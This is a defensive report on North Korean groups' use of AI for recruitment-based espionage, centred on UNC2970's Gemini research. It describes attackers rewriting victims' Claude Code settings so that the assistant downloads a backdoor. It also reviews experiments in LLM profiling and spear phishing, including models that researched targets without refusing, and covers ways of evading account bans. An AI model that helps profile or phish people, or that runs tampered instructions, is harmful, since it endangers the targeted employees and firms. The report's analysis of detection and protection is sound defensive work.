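UNC2970 could also research salaries with a local model, but job adverts change constantly, and a local model is limited to its training data unless its users connect it to a search engine or supply documents. Gemini can search the web. Nobody has reported that UNC2970 switched to local models after Google disabled its assets.

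### Fake companies and bulk phishing

Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026), published on October 29, is the broadest comparison of North Korean groups. Microsoft placed the most active ones on a four-stage scale, which IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026) describes in detail. Jade Sleet, Coral Sleet and Jasper Sleet used AI throughout their work, which put them in the top stage, "operationalized". Four others, including Diamond Sleet and Onyx Sleet, were "accelerating", and Emerald Sleet was "expanding". Microsoft put no North Korean group in the lowest stage, "emerging".

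Jade Sleet's June 2026 campaign looks most like the attack Google thought UNC2970 was preparing. In one week, the group posed as recruiters for three fake companies. The first was supposedly a blockchain intelligence firm that used AI, and the recruiters approached people in cybersecurity, AI, blockchain and recruitment. Each company had its own web domains and social media profiles, and the recruiters seemed to know the industry.

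Jade Sleet invented employers, whereas UNC2970 has mostly used the names of real ones, such as BAE Systems. A fake company has no real human resources department that a suspicious candidate could call, and the hackers control its website. It also has no reputation, so they have to create a convincing history and staff for it. A language model can write this material quickly, which may be why a group could use three fake companies in a week.

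Security firms generally regard Jade Sleet as the same group as UNC4899, which Google had found using Gemini for coding and research on software flaws in 2025. If they are the same group, it had used AI for technical work and probably for recruitment. UNC2970 is a separate cluster, and the June campaign does not show what UNC2970 did with its own research.

The most concrete example of bulk phishing comes from Onyx Sleet. Microsoft found more than 100 PDF lures from August and September 2026 that the group used against South Korean users, each with details specific to its target. According to the files' metadata, the group produced dozens at a time within minutes. Onyx Sleet is Microsoft's name for Andariel, so this is probably the group that sent thousands of prompts about software flaws.

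Microsoft considered it highly likely that an AI platform had made the lures. The timing is limited evidence for this, because ordinary office software can also insert names and job titles into dozens of copies of a document within minutes. It would be much stronger evidence if the text differed substantially between files, since nobody could write that many different documents so quickly by hand.

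Microsoft inferred Jade Sleet's use of AI from the speed and breadth of the group's campaign, while Google found UNC2970's use of Gemini in the model's records. Google's evidence of AI use is therefore stronger, but Microsoft had better evidence that the group it described approached people. Neither company published a case in which a North Korean group asked a named model about a type of job and then sent a victim a matching fake offer.

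IntelFusions summarizes several other cases. Coral Sleet had been adding malware to private software projects on GitHub, a code-storage service, since April 2026. It had very probably built the system it used for this with an AI development platform. Sapphire Sleet had "likely" used AI in an August attack on software written in the Rust programming language. Jasper Sleet was using AI to keep the stories of several fake workers consistent.

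### Tampering with victims' coding assistants

On November 16, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that UNC1069, now named MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, had broken into several cryptocurrency organizations in North America and Europe and used the victims' own AI tools against them.

It got in through what Reddy calls "AI-enabled social engineering". CoinLab's *Google reports AI-tool tampering in attacks on crypto firms* (2026) mentions fake recruiters, so part of the deception resembled UNC2970's. AI may have helped with the recruiters' messages or appearance, as in the deepfake campaign of 2025.

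The group then reached the victims' internal code repositories. It changed the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, so that the assistant downloaded a backdoor, according to Bureau of AI's *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code* (2026). Attackers can use coding assistants to run programs on a developer's computer. Developers are used to seeing these assistants run programs, so a backdoor that arrives this way may attract less attention than one in an email.

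The hackers did not need a Claude account for this step. Banning every North Korean user would not have stopped the altered settings from working, because the victims were legitimate customers. UNC2970 did something similar in 2022, when it used a victim company's Microsoft Intune service to infect employees' computers. In both cases, the intruders had to get into the company's systems before they could abuse a tool it trusted.

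Google's report also covers an exposed server with an AI system that could search for software flaws and exploit them automatically. EconoTimes' *Suspected North Korean Group Turned Claude Code Settings Into Malware Route* (2026) describes the server as separate from the attacks on cryptocurrency firms, so it should not be counted as another North Korean case.

*North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the FBI blamed North Korean hackers for stealing more than $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Security experts believe that North Korean hackers use AI for target research and social engineering. Other cases support that belief, but it does not establish how much AI contributed to the Binance theft. UNC2970 is also known for espionage rather than stealing cryptocurrency.

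### What changed between February and November 2026

The clearest change was in the use of AI agents. In March, Microsoft had seen only early experiments with them, limited by poor reliability and the risks to the hackers' operations. CyberScoop reported at the time that North Korean groups were using AI inside networks they had already entered, for example to find sensitive records and study security controls. In late October, Microsoft saw two North Korean groups, Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet, start using ARTEX, a free AI agent system for testing a network's defenses by attacking it.

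Microsoft published this on October 29, so it had been watching the two groups use ARTEX for a few days at most. It took their quick adoption as a sign that North Korea would try new AI tools as soon as they appeared. This conclusion is reasonable, but it is too early to know what the groups achieved with ARTEX. According to IntelFusions, Microsoft still judged that people were directing North Korean operations.

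Later published cases were also larger and involved more direct action against victims. In February, Google described research by UNC2970 and reported no attack. By November, Microsoft and Google had linked AI to fake recruiters who contacted people, lures that reached South Korean users and a backdoor inside cryptocurrency firms. Some of this change may reflect differences in reporting. Microsoft looked for signs of AI in attacks, while most earlier findings came from the companies that ran the chatbots, which often couldn't see what users did next. Microsoft's ranking also describes the groups in October, so it doesn't establish how they ranked in February.

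None of these later findings refers to UNC2970 by name, and neither Google nor any other company appears to have publicly reported a new use of AI by the group since February. The closest is Microsoft's entry on Diamond Sleet, whose activity overlaps with UNC2970's. Diamond Sleet had created fake telecommunications companies with tailored personas and had targeted the oil and gas industry for the first time since 2023.

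UNC2970 and Diamond Sleet may not be two names for the same group. Mandiant connected UNC2970 to an attack on a multinational energy company in June 2024, when Microsoft believed Diamond Sleet was not targeting oil and gas. The energy company may have been in another business, such as nuclear power, or Microsoft may not have seen the attack. But if it was an oil or gas company and Microsoft did know about the attack, Microsoft attributed it to someone other than Diamond Sleet.

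## How much AI profiling helps an attacker

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that language models can be a "strategic force multiplier" in reconnaissance, because their speed and accuracy replace manual work. But it also wrote that it had not yet seen state-backed groups achieve "breakthrough capabilities" that would fundamentally change the threat.

AI can be a force multiplier, letting the same number of people do more of what they already do, without being a breakthrough that lets them do something new. UNC2970 was already sending tailored job offers in 2022, so a faster way to look up jobs and salaries is only a multiplier for this group. A very large multiplier would amount to a breakthrough, because a group that went from tailoring offers for ten people a week to ten thousand would in effect have a new ability. Google did not say how large the multiplier is for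 any group, but several experiments have measured the time, cost and success of AI profiling and phishing.

The statement about breakthroughs describes late 2025, and Google's view of AI in hacking has since changed. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that criminals had an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw, and that it believed AI had helped develop the exploit. This was the first such case it had found. It titled its November report "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". Google's short companion post, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), describes hackers as "shifting to autonomous attacks".

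Its claims about researching targets changed less. In May it still described the main benefit as saved labor, which left hackers more time for strategy. It added that hackers, like other users, most often used language models for research and troubleshooting.

UNC2970 may also gain less from AI than weaker groups do, because it already has a government behind it. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) covers attackers who lack a government's resources.

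### Students and marketing emails

In the best-known early experiment, described in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 students and other people connected to universities. The participants gave their university and field and agreed to receive targeted marketing emails. They did not know that the emails would imitate phishing or that the researchers would count their clicks.

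The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups of about 25. One group received an adapted spam email, and another received an email written by human experts. For the other two groups, an AI program searched the web for each participant, usually read two to five pages and wrote a profile. A language model then wrote an email based on the profile. For one of these two groups, a human reviewer could correct the profile or the email before the program sent it.

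Only 12% of the first group clicked the link. The click rate was 54% for both the experts' email and the fully automated emails, and 56% for the AI emails with human corrections. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), a journal version of the study, reports the same rates.

The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. In 8%, the program found the right person but little information, and in 4% it profiled someone else. The models never refused to do the research, although most refused when the researchers openly asked for a phishing email.

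The experiment doesn't isolate the value of the profiles, so it can't show whether profiling made the AI program's emails as good as the experts'. The experts sent everyone in their group the same invitation to work on research projects, and needed to know only that the recipients belonged to a university. The AI program researched every recipient and did no better. An email that suits a whole profession may therefore work about as well as one written for an individual. UNC2970's Gemini searches, as Google described them, were also about types of job rather than particular people.

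Some evidence supports the opposite view. About 40% of the participants who explained their reaction to an AI email said the personal details had made them trust it, compared with about 20% for the experts' email. The groups were also too small for the researchers to detect a difference of ten percentage points between the methods.

Heiding and colleagues estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. They assumed that a successful attack earns $136 and that building the AI program costs about $16,000 in labor. The attacker would break even after targeting roughly 2,900 to 54,000 people, depending on how many clicks lead to money. This model fits a criminal who wants many small payments. For UNC2970, one engineer with access to the right designs could be worth more than thousands of students, so neither the $136 nor the factor of 50 applies.

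### A test on 7,741 university employees

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test as part of a German university's regular phishing training. They started with only email addresses. For each address that appeared online, their program read the top five search results, wrote a profile, chose a suitable false sender and composed an email. It used fairly small models on the researchers' own computers.

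For comparison, a senior security researcher wrote 100 personalized emails by hand, with five minutes to research each person and two minutes to write each email. Other employees received generic emails.

| Type of email | Heiding and colleagues (101 people) | Czybik and colleagues (7,741 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 12% | 3.7% written by AI, 4.1% by people |
| Written by experts | 54%, one email for the whole group | 24.2%, one email for each person |
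| Researched and written by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Same, with human corrections | 56% | Not tested |

The AI-personalized emails got 2.74 times as many clicks as the generic ones according to the preprint, and 2.4 times as many according to *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary by BIFOLD, the Berlin institute that led the study.

Both ratios probably overstate the value of the personal details. Most of the people who received generic emails had no public information linked to their addresses, so they may have differed from the others in their work or habits. Czybik and colleagues also sent generic emails to some employees who did have such information. On average, about 6% of them clicked, with rates from 3.3% to 7.6% depending on the email and the amount of information. Compared with those rates, personalization less than doubled the click rate. These comparison groups had only about 100 members each,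 so the true effect could be somewhat larger or smaller.

More information did not make the AI's emails more effective. Employees with the longest profiles clicked on 6.3% of these emails, about half the rate for everyone else. Models with a lot of material paraphrased more and strayed from the person's actual work, so the emails contained fewer recognizable details. People with a large public profile may also be more careful, although they were not significantly less likely to click on generic emails.

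The security researcher used the same kind of material but made better choices about what to mention. A group like UNC2970 approaches few people, so it can have an operator make those choices. This suggests that the group could benefit from using AI for research and still have good reason to have an operator write the offer.

Stronger models may have narrowed the gap. Czybik and colleagues got better profiles from ChatGPT in a small trial with volunteers. KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* reported in September 2026 that people in a Brigham Young University study were more likely to fall for AI-written scams than human-written ones.

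The overall click rates of the two experiments in the table also differ greatly, probably in large part because the participants had different expectations. The German employees knew that a phishing exercise was coming, and the American participants had signed up for marketing emails. Neither is usually true of engineers at defense companies, so 10% and 54% are not good estimates of how many would respond to UNC2970.

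### Profiles of individuals

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, measured research on targets separately from phishing. They built an AI agent that starts with a person's name and employer and searches the web. It discards pages that seem to be about someone else and uses the facts it finds to decide what to search for next. They tested it on 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part and checked every fact by hand.

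| Who did the research | Facts per person | Correct | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search, without the agent | 17 | 4% | 37 seconds |

With Gemini, the agent was slightly slower than the human experts. It still saved labor, because nobody had to watch it and an attacker could run many copies at once for less than $3 per person. It also found six times as many facts. But about seven of its 96 facts were wrong, and a recruiter who praises an engineer for somebody else's project could lose the engineer's trust. An operator would have to check the facts before using them.

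The last row is the most relevant to UNC2970, because Google did not report that the group had built an agent around Gemini. When Chen and colleagues simply asked Gemini 2.5 Pro about a person and let it search the web and reason, nearly everything it returned was wrong. Gemini's Deep Research mode, which carries out longer searches, refused every request. In the simpler test, 92% of GPT-4o's facts were correct, but it found only nine per person.

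If UNC2970's operators asked Gemini about particular engineers in this way, they may have received many wrong answers. Questions about companies, jobs and salaries should be easier, since many web pages cover them and there is less risk of mixing up two people with the same name. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test for company research.

An agent can also infer facts that no single page contains. In a second test, on 30 volunteers from various backgrounds, the agent used posts about cafés and restaurants to work out where one volunteer's family lived and roughly how wealthy the volunteer was. The volunteer confirmed both. An estimate of wealth would help a fake recruiter decide how much to offer.

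### Whether a search engine would do

UNC2970 arguably didn't need Gemini to profile its targets. LinkedIn shows people's employers, job titles and careers, and job adverts describe the duties and sometimes the pay. Before any reported use of AI, the group had copied a BAE Systems vacancy and apparently edited it to suit a candidate.

Without web access, the best model that Chen and colleagues tested was correct less than 7% of the time. The useful information came from public pages, where a person could also have found it, which supports the skeptic's view. Google did not report that Gemini had given UNC2970 anything secret.

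A model can save an attacker time even when the facts are already easy to find. A search engine returns a list of pages, which somebody then has to read, compare and summarize. A model can do most of that work, and for many companies at once.

AI also helps with some research that a search engine does poorly. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents identified the owners of online profiles after the researchers had removed names, links and account names. The agents searched the web for people who matched the remaining details, such as interests and institutions. This could matter for security researchers, because UNC2970 has probably targeted them before and some of them publish under pseudonyms. Google did not report that the group had used Gemini to identify anyone.

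AI also helps attackers work in foreign languages. An operator who reads English slowly could have a model summarize twenty job adverts, explain an unfamiliar qualification and translate a German company's vacancies. Poor grammar used to be a sign of phishing, and Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that models can largely remove such signs. Whoever wrote the status messages in UNC2970's MISTPEN malware had weak English, so the group may benefit more than fluent speakers would. The experiments probably miss most of this benefit, because they compared AI with human experts who had no obvious difficulty with the language.

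The skeptic is therefore right about the facts but underestimates how much labor AI profiling saves. How much that helps depends on what else an operator has to do.

### What a faster start is worth

Heiding and colleagues timed themselves as they prepared four phishing emails without AI. On average, they needed 23 minutes and 27 seconds to research a target and 10 minutes and 10 seconds to write the email, or 33 minutes and 37 seconds in all. With AI, a person spent an average of 2 minutes and 41 seconds on corrections.

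These figures allow a simple calculation of how many people one operator could approach in a week. It rests on three assumptions:

- The operator works 40 hours, or 2,400 minutes, and does nothing else.
- Preparation takes as long for UNC2970 as it did for the researchers.
- AI shortens the preparation but not the conversation that follows.

The number of people an operator can approach is 2,400 divided by the minutes of preparation and conversation per person. No source gives the working time UNC2970 spends on each conversation, so the 30 minutes and five hours below are only illustrations. They are averages over everyone the operator approaches, including people who never reply.

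| Conversation per person | People per week without AI | People per week with AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71 | 894 | 12.5 times |
| 30 minutes | 38 | 73 | 1.9 times |
| 5 hours | 7.2 | 7.9 | 1.1 times |

AI profiling makes a large difference to an attacker who sends one email and waits for a click. It helps much less when an operator spends five hours on each target, because preparation is only a tenth of that work. Even instant research would save at most a tenth of the operator's time, enough to target less than one additional person a week.

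The first row may also exaggerate the advantage, because the researchers tried to collect as much by hand as their program did, and an attacker might not bother. The expert in Czybik and colleagues' study spent seven minutes on each person and still got more clicks than the AI. At that speed, an operator could approach 343 people a week without AI, and the increase from using AI would fall from 12.5 times to 2.6 times. The time with AI is also uncertain. Heiding and colleagues used 4 minutes and 24 seconds per person in their cost model, which would reduce the 894 people to 545.

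AI would help UNC2970 more if it also shortened the conversations. If a model halved the five hours of conversation, an operator who still did all the research by hand could contact 13 people a week, compared with 7.9 for one who used AI only for research. Google Threat Intelligence Group calls the use of AI in such conversations "rapport-building phishing", but does not attribute it to UNC2970.

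The calculation measures the number of people approached, but UNC2970 may not want to approach many more. A defense company has a limited number of engineers or executives with access to the right files. If fifty of them received job offers in the same week, one would probably mention it to a colleague or report it. The group might do better to use the saved time to choose people more carefully, and the number of targets would not reflect that benefit.

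### From a click to a fake job

In the experiments, a person receives one email and either clicks a link or doesn't. UNC2970's attacks take more steps, because the victim has to keep talking to a stranger and then run a program the stranger supplied. People who click a link out of curiosity may stop well before running the program.

Clicks are an imperfect measure even for ordinary phishing. Townsend (2026), in *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing*, reported on an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks. The analysis suggests companies should also measure how many employees give away their passwords and how many report the message. For a fake recruiter, reporting may matter most, since one employee who becomes suspicious can warn everyone else the group is talking to.

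The experiments may understate what AI could do for UNC2970. They used models that are old or small by the standards of late 2026. The group can also correct mistakes during a conversation, which isn't possible with a single automated email. A target who replies reveals more about their work and ambitions, which a model could use to improve the offer.

Other differences suggest that AI profiling would help UNC2970 less than Chen and colleagues' results imply. Half of the main participants in their study were academics, who publish their work and often get invitations from strangers. That makes them easier to profile, and perhaps easier to deceive, than people who do secret work. Chen and colleagues describe their results as a likely upper limit. The first profile also matters less in a long conversation, because by the second week the target is judging how the recruiter behaves and whether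 the job seems real.

A more realistic experiment would be hard to justify ethically. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) cites "substantial ethical concerns" as the reason for not sending AI-written phishing emails to the people they were written for. Participants instead rated how suspicious various emails looked. Deceiving an engineer for weeks with a fake job would do more harm than a misleading email, particularly if the engineer started planning to resign.

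The closest published substitute is a harmless part of the second test by Chen and colleagues. They gave each of the 30 volunteers ten job suggestions, half based on the agent's profile of that person and half on less information. The volunteers chose the five they found most attractive without knowing which were which. Suggestions based on the profile won 90% of comparisons with suggestions made without knowledge of the person, 83% with those from a model with web search, and 73% with those from a model that could search and reason.

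This is fairly good evidence that a detailed profile helps an attacker choose a tempting job. It also shows that much simpler research helps, though less, since the detailed profile's advantage shrank as the competing model improved. But the volunteers only had to say which jobs they liked, not trust a recruiter or open a file, and the profiles covered their personal lives as well as their work. Research like UNC2970's, on employers and types of job, would probably improve an offer less than knowing the person would.

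## What Google did and how targeted firms can protect themselves

Google disabled the "assets" behind UNC2970's research. Google Threat Intelligence Group did not define the word, but elsewhere in its February 2026 report it mentioned disabling "projects and accounts". A project is a workspace from which a developer's own software can send requests to Gemini. Google (2026) mentioned only accounts in its short public summary, and the full report uses "assets" for nearly every hacking group, so readers can't tell from the word whether UNC2970 had anything more than a few accounts.

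Google also wrote that Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, had used what it learned from such cases to strengthen "both classifiers and the model itself". A classifier is a separate model that flags requests or responses that look like misuse. Strengthening Gemini itself presumably meant training it to refuse more such requests. Google published no before-and-after test, so outsiders can't tell how much either change helped.

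Both changes should work best against requests that are suspicious in themselves, such as APT31's request to analyze possible attacks on specific US targets. UNC2970 asked about companies, jobs and pay, and Google could hardly train Gemini to refuse those questions without making it useless to job seekers.

Google Threat Intelligence Group also took "broader action" against hackers' campaigns "based on their operational security failures", meaning mistakes that expose the hackers or their equipment. It gave no examples, and this action, like the other countermeasures described in the same paragraph, may not have covered UNC2970. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* describes one such mistake from 2025, when an Iranian group exposed its own servers while asking Gemini for help.

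### What Google has not said

Google did not explain how it found UNC2970's accounts, though it almost certainly had evidence beyond the questions themselves.

Google also gave no date for disabling the accounts. An investigator who finds a spy's account has a reason to wait before closing it, because closing it alerts the spy and the investigator can no longer see whom the spy plans to approach. But waiting also gives the spy more time to finish the research.

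Google did not say whether it warned the companies that UNC2970 had researched. A warning would have let them tell their engineers to expect fake job offers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, says the company shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", but that doesn't establish that it warned every intended victim.

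Nobody appears to have publicly reported that UNC2970 returned to Gemini. The lack of reports is weak evidence that the group stayed away, since a returning operator would use a new account that Google might not link to the group.

Google may also have seen more than it published. Six days after the report, Hultquist (2026) wrote in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that North Korean and Iranian hackers had progressed to using AI as a tool that can "develop social engineering itself". This goes further than the research Google attributed to UNC2970, the only North Korean group it named in the report. But the statement could be a loose summary, since the Iranian group APT42 did use Gemini that way.

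### Telling a spy from a job seeker

A company that runs a chatbot can look for misuse in single requests, in everything one account does, or in outside information about who owns the account.

**Single requests** are the easiest to check, and software can screen them before the model answers. This works for a request to write a fake login page, but it fails when someone asks what a radar engineer earns, because an engineer, a recruiter and a spy would all use the same words. Google Threat Intelligence Group described a similar problem with malware that sent Gemini requests for code. A reviewer who didn't know the requests came from malware would probably have seen nothing wrong with them.

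Asking users to explain their requests wouldn't help much, because hackers lie about who they are. According to iTnews, some posed as students in capture-the-flag competitions, where people practice hacking on systems built for that purpose.

Checking each request on its own misses nearly all research like UNC2970's if the check is lenient, and turns away honest people if it is strict. It intrudes fairly little on privacy, since nobody has to read the request or connect it to the user's other conversations.

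Patterns across an account's requests provide more context. Someone who studies vacancies at a dozen arms manufacturers, compares their pay and then asks for a friendly message to an engineer is probably recruiting, but a genuine headhunter in the defense industry does the same. Looking for such patterns can also miss an operator who asks only a few questions.

To find such patterns, the company has to keep conversations and analyze them together, and an employee may have to read some of them. Many people hide a job search from their colleagues, so honest users have a good reason to object to this.

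**Outside information** includes sign-up details, payments and network (IP) addresses, which investigators can compare with traces of known attacks. For example, Starks (2026), in *International security agencies warn about North Korean hackers exploiting job seekers*, reported that WaterPlum, the hackers behind Contagious Interview, and North Korean IT workers had used the same IP addresses to reach laptop farms and to apply for jobs at a Japanese cryptocurrency exchange. Those applications might have looked ordinary to anyone who saw only the text.

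But a matching IP address can mislead investigators. Customers of one virtual private network may share an address, and hackers sometimes route their traffic through a stranger's infected computer. Investigators also have nothing to match if a group has left no earlier traces. And they can no longer infer much from an attack's sophistication, because AI now lets individuals run operations that recently required many skilled people, according to Anthropic.

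This method intrudes on the people under investigation because it combines their conversations with information from elsewhere, but it should affect far fewer people than analyzing every account would. Google Threat Intelligence Group's February report doesn't give the number of honest users Google investigated or banned by mistake.

### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose in one month a million accounts ask a chatbot about technical jobs and salaries, and 20 of them belong to hackers preparing fake job offers. A classifier that checks each request separately flags 90% of the hackers' accounts and 1% of the honest ones.

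The classifier finds 18 of the 20 hackers. It also flags about 10,000 honest users, which is 1% of the other 999,980. The chance that a flagged account belongs to a hacker is therefore:

18 ÷ (18 + 10,000) = 0.18%, or about 1 in 557

The result is poor because the base rate, the share of accounts that belong to hackers, is so low. If half of the million accounts belonged to hackers, the same classifier would be right about 99% of the time when it flagged an account.

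The next table adds invented results for the other two methods.

| Method | Hackers' accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that belong to hackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | 18 of 20 | 10,000 | 0.18% |
| Patterns across an account | 16 of 20 | 1,000 | 1.6% |
| Outside information about the owner | 10 of 20 | 1 | 91% |

The company could not ban everyone the classifier flagged. Reviewing each flagged account for ten minutes would take one employee about 42 forty-hour weeks and would mean reading the conversations of 10,000 honest people. At least half of the flagged accounts would belong to hackers only if the classifier wrongly flagged no more than 18 honest users, or about one in 56,000.

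Outside information gives far fewer false alarms but misses half the hackers. A company can combine the methods, for example by checking only the flagged accounts against known hackers' addresses. It can also start from one hacker's account and look for others that behave the same way.

The real numbers for Gemini are not public. But spies are surely a tiny minority of the people who ask about salaries, so any method that relies on the questions alone will mostly flag honest users.

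### Replacing a banned account

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers were trying to get anonymous access to the paid versions of AI models on a large scale. Some used software that automatically registers accounts and replaces those that AI companies close, and they used free trials to cover part of the cost. Others pooled many accounts behind a relay, which passes on requests and can hide who sent them. Google did not report that UNC2970 did any of this.

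A ban only briefly interrupts an attacker with a supply of new accounts. A group that mainly asks about companies and pay would lose little, because it could ask the same questions from another account. Sharing accounts also makes patterns harder to find, because one account may contain questions from many people.

Attackers can also use someone else's account. Anthropic described criminals who stole a company's API key, a code that lets software use an AI model at the account owner's expense. They used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Because the account owner is a victim in such a case, the remedy is to cancel the key rather than ban the customer.

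Google Threat Intelligence Group suggests that AI companies analyze network data associated with relay services, which could reveal many related accounts at once. But companies can't safely block every relay because, as Google noted in its February report, some relay software is popular with people whose countries censor the internet.

Some hackers, such as Kimsuky, run models locally and so need no account. Banning accounts is still worthwhile against groups that use Gemini, because each new account takes some effort to set up and gives the operator another chance to make a revealing mistake.

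### Advice for employees

Google can disrupt UNC2970's research, but it can't stop a job offer that has already reached an engineer. These offers often arrive by personal email or messaging app, so the targeted firm depends mostly on its employees' judgment until a file reaches a work computer.

Many people don't suspect that a fake profile could belong to a spy. In an April 2022 survey of LinkedIn and Facebook users, the University of Portsmouth asked why someone might create a fake profile. About 80% said fraud and 64% said economic espionage. Three quarters said they had knowingly received requests from suspicious profiles, but 53% could not name a state that creates them.

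The *Think Before You Link* campaign by Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) and the FBI's leaflet of the same name both tell employees to recognize a suspicious profile, realize that it may be a threat, report it to a security manager and remove it from their network.

CPNI's *Think before you link*, an older British page, warns that fake recruiters try to get as much information as possible from their targets. An employee who remembered only this warning might refuse to discuss work but still open UNC2970's job description, and the group's malware can then collect the information without the employee revealing anything.

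### Checking the recruiter

The FBI advises people to accept online contacts only from those they know or whose identities they have verified. A web search is not enough to verify a contact who may belong to UNC2970, because the group copies real people's profiles and genuine job adverts.

A better check is to call the supposed employer on a number that did not come from the recruiter and ask whether the recruiter works there and sent the offer. This would very likely have exposed the BAE Systems offer of June 2024 before the victim opened the file. It should also have exposed the fake Amazon recruiter in 2022 and the fake Meta recruiter who approached the Spanish aerospace employee. The check still works if the recruiter uses AI to correct bad English.

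The candidate must get the number from a reliable source. TechRadar's *This North Korean recruitment scam was so convincing it even fooled Google* reported in August 2026 that fake websites from Operation Dream Job had appeared at the top of search results. An official company register or a current employee would be safer than the first search result.

A phone call is also less useful when the company itself is invented, as Jade Sleet's was. The candidate then has to check whether anyone outside the company can confirm that it has real staff and customers.

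In February 2022, the FBI advised employers to search for false job adverts in their name, have websites remove them and report the crime. It also recommended using recruitment sites' settings to prevent strangers from posting through a company's account. Searching might uncover a fake recruiter's LinkedIn profile, but BAE Systems could not have found an altered advert that UNC2970 sent privately over WhatsApp.

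### Files and software

Fake employers often tell candidates to download something. The WaterPlum hackers do this during interviews, according to *North Korean hackers infect thousands of devices across 100 countries* (Greig, 2026). Greig cites a September advisory in which American, Japanese, Australian and German agencies found that WaterPlum had infected at least 30,000 devices between December 2025 and July 2026.

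WaterPlum is a separate group from UNC2970 and mainly steals cryptocurrency. Starks reports that the agencies placed WaterPlum under North Korea's Munitions Industry Department. But both groups depend on a job candidate opening a stranger's file.

UNC2970's past attacks suggest that employees should never open a job description with a program the recruiter supplied. A genuine one should open in any ordinary PDF reader. Following this rule would have stopped the attacks of June 2024 and August 2025, in which the victims received a doctored copy of SumatraPDF. In the 2024 case, ordinary readers could not open the file, which should have been a warning.

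The rule would not have protected people who downloaded a malicious viewer from the imitation Enveil websites in 2026. An employer can reduce this risk by allowing only approved programs on work computers. The check has to cover library files as well as main programs, or it would miss UNC2970's version of SumatraPDF.

A clean antivirus scan is weak evidence that a computer is free of malware. Anthropic described a Russian espionage group whose AI agents monitored whether security products detected its malware, then rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Nobody has reported UNC2970 doing this.

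Skills tests are harder to refuse, because running unfamiliar software may be a normal part of the job. Candidates should at least keep such tests off their employer's computers. This would have kept the fake Amazon and Meta tests from giving hackers direct access to the victims' company networks. The hackers could still have infected a home computer and perhaps stolen saved passwords for work accounts, so a spare computer with no personal or work accounts is safer.

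Employers can also block WhatsApp's web version on work computers. The victims at the media company in 2022 and the manufacturer in 2025 both opened it there, so a block would have stopped the attackers' files from arriving that way. But the victims might then have opened the files at home, beyond the reach of monitoring like Mandiant's in 2022. Blocking WhatsApp therefore makes most sense for a company that also keeps personal computers away from its network and files.

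### Profiles and job adverts

The FBI tells employees to review their social media settings and control what strangers can see, particularly about security clearances. A clearance permits access to secret material, which makes its holder a more obvious target for a spy. A detailed career history would also have helped UNC2970 decide which requirements to remove from the BAE Systems advert.

Small details matter more when software can collect them from thousands of pages. The Russian group in Anthropic's report used AI to gather public information and build lists of people to phish. Its targets included drone manufacturers and other defense companies.

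But people use LinkedIn so that real recruiters can find them, and hiding information makes that harder. Few engineers would remove their employer and job title, and those two details may have been all that UNC2970 needed for its 2025 offer.

The FBI's advice is about personal profiles, but the same reasoning applies to a company's job adverts. An advert can list the skills an applicant needs without naming a sensitive project, the team working on it or the company's network security products. The company can share those details with candidates after checking who they are.

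Removing salaries from job adverts would achieve less, because spies can estimate pay from other adverts. Some US states also require many employers to publish a pay range, and applicants want to know what a job pays.

Shorter job adverts alone would probably not have stopped any of the documented attacks. UNC2970 could still have copied the BAE Systems vacancy, since even a brief advert is authentic if the company wrote it. At most, the group would have had less material to make the offer convincing or to decide whom to approach.

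### Reporting an approach

When an employee reports a suspicious recruiter to the company's security team, the team can warn colleagues, search other computers for any file the recruiter sent and report the recruiter's profile to LinkedIn. The FBI also takes reports directly.

Reporting to the security team is useful even after someone has opened the file. In 2022, UNC2970 kept talking to a victim after security software had detected the malware. A prompt report would have ended that conversation and preserved the messages as evidence. If the engineer at the European manufacturer in 2025 had become suspicious and called the security team within the first hour, the team might have isolated the computer before the intruders reached the servers.

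The main obstacle to reporting a fake recruiter is that it can mean admitting to a job search. An employee who fears that a manager will find out has a strong reason to keep quiet, especially after opening the recruiter's file on a work computer. Companies can make reporting easier by promising that the security team will keep reports confidential and won't tell managers about the job offer.

NPSA's timetable for its campaign includes four to six weeks of preparation, twelve weeks of activity and four weeks of follow-up, when organizations evaluate their reporting statistics. Reports may rise during the campaign because employees have started to report recruiters they would previously have ignored or answered, even if the number of spies approaching them hasn't changed.
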